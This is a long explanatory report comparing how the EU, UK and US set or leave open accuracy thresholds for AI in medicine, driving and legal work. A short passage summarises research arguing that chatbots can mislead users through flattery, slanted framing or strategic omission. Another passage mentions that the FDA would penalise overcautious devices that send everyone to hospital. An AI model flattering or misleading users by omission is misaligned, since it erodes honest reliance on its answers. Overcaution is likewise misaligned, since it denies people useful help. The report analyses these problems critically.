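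That choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a healthy person and send them for an unnecessary examination. The broad tool finds six more melanomas than the narrow one but causes 270 more false alarms, or 45 for each extra cancer. A hospital should buy the broad tool if it considers a missed melanoma more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm, and the narrow tool if it puts the ratio lower. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some ethicists reject the calculation altogether, because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

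Combining metrics into a single score makes this judgement harder to see. Developers can adjust the F-score with a weight called β, and a higher β gives more importance to recall. With the figures above, β has to exceed about 5 before the score ranks the broad tool first. Few hospital managers could tell from a β of 5 how many false alarms the developer was willing to accept to detect one more cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore lean towards reporting metrics separately, so that deployers and authorities can see both recall and precision. The provider still has to make a judgement, though, because it needs a threshold for each metric and has to decide which threshold should be stricter.

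If the test data includes too few cases from a group, failures in that group can go unnoticed whichever metric is used. Suppose two of the 20 melanomas were on dark skin and the broad tool missed both. Its overall recall would still be 90%. To prevent this, the Act requires accuracy figures for relevant groups, but a provider needs enough cases in each group to produce them. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the test data as in the full dataset. But two sexes, five ethnic groups and six age bands make 60 combinations, too many for 20 melanomas to fill. The developer therefore has to choose which characteristics to represent accurately, and that determines whose risk the test measures well.

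Seemingly clerical choices about the data can also affect the measured accuracy. If a dataset has several photographs of each patient, the developer can keep all of a patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set. This better shows how the tool will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the test set for features of individual photographs. Photographs from different cameras, or a surplus of easy cases, can also distort the result. A developer can estimate some of the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many alternative test sets from the same data and measuring how much the score varies. These sets will contain no dark-skinned patients if the original data has none.

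The threshold for acceptance depends on what the tool will replace, so the same product, with the same declared recall, could be appropriate for one use in a hospital but not for another. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a family doctor who refers suspicious moles. If the detector takes over the dermatologists' check-ups, it should outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements the family doctor, a lower level may be enough, since most patients would otherwise not see a specialist at all.

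Comparing a tool with humans also leaves many questions open. The provider has to decide whether to compare it with an average dermatologist or the best one, and whether it must do better on every metric or only some. Patients may find it harder to contest a program's decision than a doctor's, which is a reason to demand more from the program. For an entirely new procedure, there may be nothing to compare the tool with, so someone has to judge whether the expected harm is acceptable.

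### The British version of the duty

Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, contains a similar open-ended duty. The regulator told organisations that use AI to infer things about people to make sure the system is "sufficiently statistically accurate" for their purposes, basing this mainly on the legal duty to treat people fairly. It set no figure and said that a system doesn't have to be 100% accurate to comply. It also warned against relying on a single overall score. If 90% of the messages in an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but useless.

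The British duty is broader in one respect. It applies to any organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, which usually includes the deployer, and it is not limited to high-risk systems. A hospital that uses an AI scribe therefore has to consider whether the scribe is accurate enough, even if no device regulator reviews it.

Data-protection law has a separate accuracy principle for the personal data itself. A prediction that someone has a 30% chance of repaying a loan late can be fair and properly labelled as an estimate even if the person then pays on time. A medical record that wrongly gives a patient demyelination is inaccurate personal data, and the patient can ask the hospital to correct it. This remedy applies to one record at a time and doesn't set how many such records should make the hospital stop using the scribe. The regulator's word "sufficiently" is as imprecise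 as "appropriate" in the AI Act.

### When accuracy is a poor target

Some critics think regulators already pay too much attention to accuracy. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models*, examine the AI Act alongside the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms, and argue that relying on accuracy to control the errors of text-generating AI can make matters worse. (Statisticians use the name "accuracy paradox" for something else, the melanoma program that scores 99.8% by finding nothing.)

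Li, Yi and Chen's argument has three parts. First, optimising for accuracy may produce text that is fluent and superficially correct, which encourages people to trust it without checking the reasoning or the sources. Second, a chatbot can mislead without saying anything false, by flattering its user, presenting a disputed view as settled, or leaving out a fact that would change the user's mind. A test that counts false sentences would miss all of this. Third, they worry about effects across society that tests of individual answers cannot detect, such as a narrowing of opinion when millions of people consult the same few models, or the loss of skills that people stop practising.

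The second strand applies to AI scribes. A note can report every remark correctly and still give the wrong impression, for instance if it records that a patient agreed to an operation but omits how long they hesitated. The UC Davis physicians partly accounted for such problems by counting omissions and scoring errors for potential harm, so a well-designed output standard can measure more than factual correctness. The Commission's definition of accuracy, as the ability to do the intended task, is broad enough to allow such a standard.

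The argument is much weaker for a melanoma detector. A laboratory can examine the tissue and check whether the tool was right, so the tool's measured errors correspond closely to the harm it does. For this kind of product, the danger is a badly chosen metric, and the remedy is better measurement. Li, Yi and Chen are more persuasive about systems with no single correct output, and about social effects, which a rule on product accuracy was unlikely to control. Their article does not show that regulators should stop asking for error rates.

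### Who should decide how much harm is tolerable

There are good reasons why Article 15 contains no figure. The Act's high-risk category includes exam scoring, hiring, credit, policing and medical devices, and no single percentage could make sense for all of them. The acceptable error rate also depends on value judgements, as the 45 false alarms per cancer illustrate. Technology changes quickly, so a figure that was ambitious when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021 could be too low by the time the duties apply, and providers might stop improving once they reached it. The Act's preamble avoids this by tying the expected level to the state of the art. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work".

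These reasons rule out a uniform figure, but they are weaker objections to separate figures for particular uses. A minimum recall for melanoma detectors wouldn't have to suit an exam-scoring program, and a regulator could raise it as products improved. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes a related argument about robustness, which it says has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should remain stable and against what kind of disturbance. It considers the planned European standards too general to do this and proposes layered standards, with specific documents for particular contexts beneath the general ones. The same structure could work for accuracy, although JTC 21 doesn't seem to have time to write the specific documents.

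The need for value judgements is an odd reason to leave the decision to a company. How many missed cancers to tolerate is partly a moral and political question, so one would normally expect an accountable public body to have a say. If it were purely scientific, the provider's engineers might be the best people to settle it. The provider also has an interest in the answer, because a lower threshold would let it launch earlier. Under the Commission's own guide to EU product law, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recount, legal requirements should be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even when no standard exists. "Appropriate level of accuracy" barely meets that test, if at all.

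Critics of the European system often direct this objection at the standards bodies. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). During the inquiry, her office had asked the Commission about its role in reviewing the standards and about how transparent and inclusive their development is. Access to the texts is also a problem. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them, yet DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight.

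*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission proposes to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation. These aims are difficult to combine, as the decision to postpone comments on the AI drafts has shown. Patients and job applicants would also gain little from having more small companies on the committee, since those companies would still represent business interests.

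For accuracy, though, the standards bodies may be the wrong place to focus reform. If they describe only procedures, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, each provider will decide how much harm is tolerable and record that decision in a document the public doesn't see. A more open JTC 21 would improve the procedures, but providers would still decide how much harm to accept.

Public authorities can still overrule the provider, because the presumption of conformity is rebuttable. Providers must write down their thresholds in advance, so an authority that thinks a detector misses too many cancers can challenge the specific threshold the provider chose. A few enforcement cases and court rulings could give "appropriate" a more definite meaning for common products, much as courts have done with "reasonable care". Until then, the provider's own figure will usually stand. To bring such challenges,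 authorities would need staff who can tell a sensible metric from one that makes a product look better than it is.

Deployers are better placed than the public to question that figure, but the Act gives them only part of the information they need. The instructions must declare the metrics and the levels, but the justification for the metrics is in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities and doesn't have to show to customers. A hospital choosing between the broad and the narrow detector can ask for that justification before signing a contract, along with the number of melanomas in the test, the results by skin type and the threshold the provider fixed beforehand. It also has to decide for itself whether the 45 false alarms are acceptable, because the provider may have tuned the product for a hospital with more dermatologists, or with none.

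## Where regulators do set or approve performance figures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the accuracy threshold of at least one AI product before clinics could buy it. The FDA examines many medical devices before they go on sale and can refuse them. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, after a trial whose accuracy goals the company had discussed with the agency beforehand. For that product, regulation does more than settle who answers for an error. Britain is attempting something similar for self-driving vehicles, but its benchmark describes a good driver and gives no number.

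### How a performance goal gets through review

The manufacturer first proposes what the device is for, which metrics suit that purpose, and the acceptance criteria, the levels the device must reach in testing. It can ask FDA staff for their views before it pays for a trial. Once it submits the results, reviewers can accept them, ask for more evidence or refuse the device. *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (Shrestha, 2025) says that manufacturers are responsible for choosing the criteria, but the FDA can insist on higher ones. Shrestha is a partner at Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

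The source of the figure depends partly on the device's regulatory route. The first device of its kind often goes through the De Novo process, where the company has no earlier product to compare it with. Later devices can use the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so the older device's results become the natural benchmark.

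Shrestha used AI to extract acceptance criteria from the public summaries of 784 AI device submissions, and checked a sample by hand. The median criterion was 80% for both sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom a device correctly clears). The devices' median results were higher, at about 90% for sensitivity and 93% for specificity. Shrestha recommends 80% as a first guess, which the company should justify with evidence such as the record of an earlier device. If an earlier device's summary gives only its results, Shrestha suggests subtracting ten percentage points from them to estimate the criterion.

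Reviewers may still reject a figure chosen this way. But a missed stroke does far more harm than a missed cataract, so criteria that cluster at 80% suggest industry custom more than a separate decision about each disease.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx, a company in Iowa, designed its program for primary care clinics. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the program reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. No doctor has to check the photographs, so the program's accuracy matters more than it would in a tool that only drafts something for a clinician to review.

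*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites in 2017. The staff who took the photographs for IDx-DR had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. Neither the readers nor the certified photographers saw the program's output.

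IDx paid for the trial, and the authors designed it with advice from the FDA on its goals and statistics. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the program before the trial began and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

| Measure | Goal | Level the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | Below 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
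| Specificity | 82.5% | Below 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The program found 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those calculated directly from these counts because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrects for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited partway through.

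The measured sensitivity exceeded the 85% goal, but the trial's formal test required only good evidence that the true sensitivity was at least 75%. The confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the results, extends down to 81.8%, so a clinic would be mistaken to treat 85% as a guaranteed minimum. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes the goals to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements", so the number of patients the company expected to recruit apparently had some influence on them.

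The main results exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The Wisconsin centre had no complete grading for 40 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues tested the worst case, in which the program was wrong about all 40, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still high enough to pass the formal test. The program couldn't produce a result from the photographs of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the raw sensitivity from 87% to 83%. That may be too harsh, because under the FDA's conditions, clinics are to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist.

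The 85% goal was higher than the detection rates of ophthalmologists in three earlier studies. Measured against the same grading scale, they found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when they examined patients' eyes. The comparison is indirect because the trial did not compare ophthalmologists with the program.

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, it also created a legal category for similar devices. Companies in that category must measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions, report confidence intervals and summarise the results on the label. The rule sets no minimum for either measure. The 85% goal applied only to IDx-DR's trial, so the next manufacturer has to argue for its own figure, and IDx-DR's results are an obvious comparison. To get a later version of IDx-DR cleared, the company had to show that it was equivalent to the previous one, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR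 v2.3*. The FDA cleared that version in 2022 based on a new analysis of data from the 2017 trial.

### Products that change or generate text

IDx-DR stayed the same throughout its trial, but companies update most software often. A US manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA clears the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA confirmed this in its clearance letter for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin.

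The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, its maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", the technology behind chatbots. The patient talks with the language model, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan the patient's clinician has set.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the UpDoc app lists no clinical study and gives no accuracy figure for the conversation. It refers to a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. The agency compared the app with an older insulin-dosing system. It also reviewed the software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes.

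The figures that do appear in the summary, in the change control plan, are strict. Updated software must pass 100% of its automated tests, and readings imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly. This is possible because each set of inputs has one correct dose, but a conversation has no equivalent. If a patient says that their blood sugar is 115 and the app records 150, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading. The plan also lets the company add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and a perfect pass rate in a new language means little if the tests don't cover the ways patients speak.

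The FDA doesn't yet have a settled method for assessing products whose generated text is itself the medical output. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed that this was neither guidance nor a change of policy. Such a product can receive almost any question and may answer the same one differently the next day, so no manufacturer can test every case. The FDA suggests assessing it roughly as medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without having faced every possible patient.

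Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the proposal. The device would first be tested in up to ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses and coping with different accents. Excessive caution would count against it, so a chatbot couldn't pass by sending everyone to hospital. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might test a lower-risk device on old patient records. It could also run the device alongside clinicians who don't see its output, and the riskiest products might need a prospective trial. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that risk would depend on how independently the software acts and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

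The FDA suggests setting the pass mark by comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). A device that only matched the median clinician would be worse than about half of all clinicians, but still a great improvement for a patient who would otherwise see nobody.

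Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA didn't explain how companies should derive their acceptance criteria for generative devices, and argues that this question should come before the discussion of test methods. The objection seems right, because test methods without acceptance criteria leave manufacturers to propose their own, much as they do now. The agency has more than 500 comments on its paper to consider before it goes further, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

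### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is already the legal standard for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

The Department for Transport published the draft principles for consultation in June 2026. Its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents wanted an even higher standard. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable one, and that going beyond international rules would delay vehicles that might save lives.

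To make the phrase testable, officials broke it down into behaviours, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the driving examiners' assessment for machines. An examiner could check, for example, whether a vehicle approaching a crossing partly hidden by a parked van slows down before anyone steps out, as a careful driver would. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane-keeping systems. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

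Serious crashes are too rare for a company to measure their rate well before launch, even though a crash rate would look more objective than an examiner's judgement. If careful drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher. The department cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. That is good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. The department also notes that the research covers one operator outside Britain and compares Waymo with average drivers, whereas the British benchmark is higher.

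Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness, because a vehicle could pass a hundred test journeys and still fail in a situation that arises once in a million miles. The British system therefore combines the two kinds of evidence. The Transport Secretary must consider the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and must later assess the whole fleet's performance each year. A separate regulator will monitor safety data once vehicles are on the road.

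A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver". It would also require the manufacturer to run a safety management system and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Assessors would evaluate the manufacturer's simulations and road tests, and the manufacturer would have to keep reporting on performance after launch. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

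The United States relies more on action after launch. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags. The federal road safety agency can order a recall if a vehicle proves dangerous. States have traditionally licensed drivers, and some, including California, require a permit for driverless cars. A driverless car can therefore go on the road without first passing a federal driving test.

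### What makes an outside standard workable

IDx-DR and self-driving vehicles share several features that help an outside body judge them and that a general-purpose text tool such as a chatbot mostly lacks.

| Condition | IDx-DR | Self-driving vehicle in Britain | General-purpose text tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defined task | Detect more than mild diabetic eye disease | Drive within the limits of its authorisation | Almost any request |
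| Agreed correct answer | Grades from expert readers | Traffic law and examiners' judgement | Often none |
| Human baseline | Ophthalmologists' detection rates | A careful and competent driver | Different for every task |
| Agency with power to refuse | FDA | Transport Secretary | Usually none before sale |

When a product has a defined task, testers know which cases to include. Without one, a company can report a high average score over thousands of questions that doesn't reflect performance on the few hundred a particular clinic will ask. If the correct answers are also agreed, two testers can reach the same error rate. In the IDx-DR trial, the readers' grades determined whether the program had made a mistake. When a chatbot gives advice on a difficult family situation, sensible people may disagree about whether it made a mistake.

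A regulator can use a human baseline as a starting point for deciding how many errors to accept, but someone still has to choose which humans to compare the product with, as with the melanoma detector. The figure has force because the regulator can refuse approval. Under the EU AI Act, most providers' thresholds aren't subject to that power before sale.

A text tool can meet more of these conditions if the regulator looks at one narrow task instead of the whole product. Two reviewers with a recording could usually agree on whether an AI scribe wrote down the right medicine and dose, even though no expert panel could agree on the perfect consultation note. They could count the same errors in notes that clinicians wrote themselves to get a baseline. A regulator could then set a limit on wrong doses without defining a good note. Britain would still lack one condition, an agency with power over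 the product, because a scribe that only summarises for a clinician's review is exempt from device law there.

### Where an approved figure falls short

Manufacturers still influence the figures that regulators approve. When a device misses one of its main criteria, according to Shrestha, the company can improve the AI, change the label to exclude a group of patients for whom the device works badly, switch to a different method of analysis, or lower the criterion and justify the new level from published research. Excluding a group may protect those patients if clinics read the label. Switching the method or lowering the criterion after a failed test is harder to defend, because a company sets the criterion in advance so that it can't adjust it to fit the result.

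Companies sometimes have a reason to propose strict criteria. Shrestha points out that a stricter criterion makes it harder for competitors to use the device as their own benchmark. The FDA can also compare a proposal with hundreds of earlier ones, which no hospital could do. A figure that has passed FDA review therefore deserves more trust than one a vendor chose alone, even if the vendor originally proposed it.

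A hospital still has to check whether the approved figure applies to its own patients. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall to less experienced photographers, a stricter reference standard and a more realistic mix of patients. The trial result is also limited, because the FDA authorised the program for one model of camera. In a later study of routine use, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, sensitivity and specificity fell for every grade of disease when the researchers included patients with missing or unusable photographs.

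Even if the program matches its approved sensitivity and specificity at every clinic, the share of its warnings that are correct will depend on how common the disease is. About three in four will be correct where one patient in four has more than mild disease, as in the trial, but only about one in three where one patient in twenty has it. A clinic with so few cases might need to arrange many more specialist appointments for each patient it helps.

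Performance can also drift, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera or begins to serve a different population. By 2025 the FDA had authorised about 1,250 AI devices, and companies had tested many of them mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. Medical Device Network reported that the agency acknowledged such tests aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. Generative products are more exposed to drift because the supplier of the underlying language model may update it without the device manufacturer's involvement.

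The FDA has therefore asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about generative devices before they are sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might have to repeat the original exam periodically and have independent clinicians review samples of real output. Innolitics, which would gain clients from an easier route to market, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a trial tests one version of a product at one time, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this exchange before but been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the new monitoring duties may require powers the agency doesn't have.

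Innolitics is right that trial results go out of date quickly, but monitoring detects a failure only after the device has been used on patients. Relying more on monitoring also weakens the agency's strongest power, which is to refuse a device before launch. A refusal stops one company's launch, whereas withdrawing a device that clinics already depend on also disrupts patients' care, so an agency may hesitate to do it over a gradual decline in performance. Relying on monitoring would be safer if the FDA and the manufacturer agreed before launch on the measured performance at which sales would stop.

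## Rules that make a person answerable for the AI's output

Doctors and lawyers can use many AI tools whose accuracy no regulator has reviewed, if a qualified person can check the output and takes responsibility for it. These rules regulate the professional rather than the tool, so the number of errors that reach patients or courts depends on how many the professional catches.

### Medical software that the FDA doesn't review

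The US Congress wrote a rule of this kind into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act removed some software that advises doctors, known as clinical decision support, from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. Covington (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) set out the four conditions that the software must meet:

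1. It is not intended to analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

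The retinal program IDx-DR and a melanoma detector do not meet all four conditions because they analyse images. The insulin app UpDoc also fails because it advises patients. A program that reads a patient's records and recommends an antibiotic to the doctor could meet all four. The conditions do not limit how often such a program may recommend the wrong antibiotic.

Congress relied on the doctor's review to make up for this. According to the law firm Katten, the software should give the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and point out what remains unknown. The antibiotic program might show the patient's allergies and kidney function, the treatment guideline it applied, and a warning that a laboratory result is still missing. A doctor who notices that the program overlooked an allergy can reject its advice. But the condition concerns the software's intended use, so the software can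 still qualify if busy doctors accept most of its recommendations without looking at the reasons.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, explains how the FDA interprets the four conditions. Under the old version, exempt software could only offer a list of treatments. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other conditions.

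Letting software recommend a single treatment spares doctors a padded list when only one makes sense. However, the 2022 guidance warned that people may be more likely to over-rely on software that gives one answer instead of several, and that concern still applies. The FDA also won't check before sale whether the single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", so in practice the maker decides.

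The FDA changed its enforcement policy, not the statute, so its future leaders could reverse the change without Congress. For now, the agency is loosening its control. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the guidance as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that a day later the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

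### The lawyer's duty to verify

Lawyers in the United States and England can buy AI research tools that no agency has approved, and the profession relies on each lawyer's duty to check the results. In July 2024 the American Bar Association applied its model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Most US states have adopted those rules in some form. According to the legal software vendor Vaquill, the opinion warns that lawyers may breach their duty of competence if they use a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* says the opinion also covers lawyers' duties to be candid with courts and to supervise others.

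The appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts. The lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts in full and found the summaries accurate, so the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read every contract in the large set. This comes close to an output standard, but the lawyer still has to decide how many contracts to test the tool on and how many mistakes are too many.

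The English High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the solicitors dismissed these as "cosmetic errors". An earlier judge could not establish that AI had caused the errors, but still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on legal research that the client had done with AI.

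The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. It started no contempt proceedings against the two lawyers, but it extended responsibility to law firm partners and the heads of barristers' chambers. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), they must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties. In future cases, courts will ask whether they took those measures.

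Courts accept no invented cases, so the duty to verify works as a strict accuracy rule for citations in the finished document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Those tests are now old, but no similar accuracy rule applies to the tools, so a lawyer could lawfully use one that performed just as badly today, as long as no invented cases remained in the filing.

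### How often courts find invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, so the total roughly tripled in just over nine months.

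The count doesn't measure how often lawyers fail to check. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same period, and the database leaves out every fabrication that no court noticed. It also includes many people who owe no professional duty. Of the 50 newest entries in a copy from early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves.

Courts respond in very different ways. The examples below come from Charlotin's database, except for the New York fee order, which Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported in October.

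| Court | Who relied on the material | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, New York | A person without a lawyer | Warning |
| Federal court, California | A lawyer using CoCounsel, a legal AI tool | Fine of $1,001 and four hours of training |
| Alabama Supreme Court | A lawyer | $17,200 in costs, limits on filing and referral to the bar |
| Georgia Supreme Court | A prosecutor | Six-month suspension from appearing before the court |
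| Federal court, New York | A lawyer | An end to the case, then an order to pay opposing lawyers nearly $39,000 |

A sanction that ends the case can punish the client for the lawyer's mistake. In the Georgia case, the supreme court also threw out the trial court's order. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge, so two people with legal training apparently failed to catch the invented cases.

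Lawyers have also submitted invented facts. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reported that New Mexico's highest court had fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. Checking testimony takes longer than looking up a case name, because someone has to consult the trial record.

### Whether reviewers notice wrong advice

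People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept its advice even when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure this by planting wrong advice and counting how often people follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians tested had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unchanged, while the others saw deliberate errors in three of the six. Physicians who saw the unchanged recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who saw the errors.

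The fall looks larger in the three cases with planted errors. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well as their colleagues on the three unaltered cases, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

Dratsch and colleagues had found an even bigger effect among radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists,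 the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

These results don't show how the doctors would have done without AI, but a simulated study of 223 health professionals compared decisions made with and without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved on their own. The review also found that explanations from an AI system don't consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, which casts doubt on Congress's faith in doctors who review the basis for a recommendation.

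Some evidence also suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers who were trying to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer, for instance when judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find the bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and three other studies that tested experts this way found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that participants often had no incentive to check properly.

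This is a good reason to distrust figures from online workers, but it can't fully explain the mammogram results, since reading mammograms is a radiologist's job. But neither the radiologists nor the physicians in Pakistan could harm a patient or lose a licence, and the researchers planted errors in 30% to 50% of the suggestions. Clinicians in a real clinic might do better because their mistakes have consequences, or worse because errors are rarer and they are tired.

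A later trial suggests that reviewers do better if they know which recommendations to check most closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, a green light could make matters worse when all the models share the same mistake.

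### What happens to real clinical notes

Evidence from clinical documentation is more encouraging about human review, at least for errors that are visible on the page. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, and a wrong word often looks odd. But AI scribes write summaries that read fluently even when a symptom is missing, so to notice the omission the clinician has to remember that the patient mentioned it.

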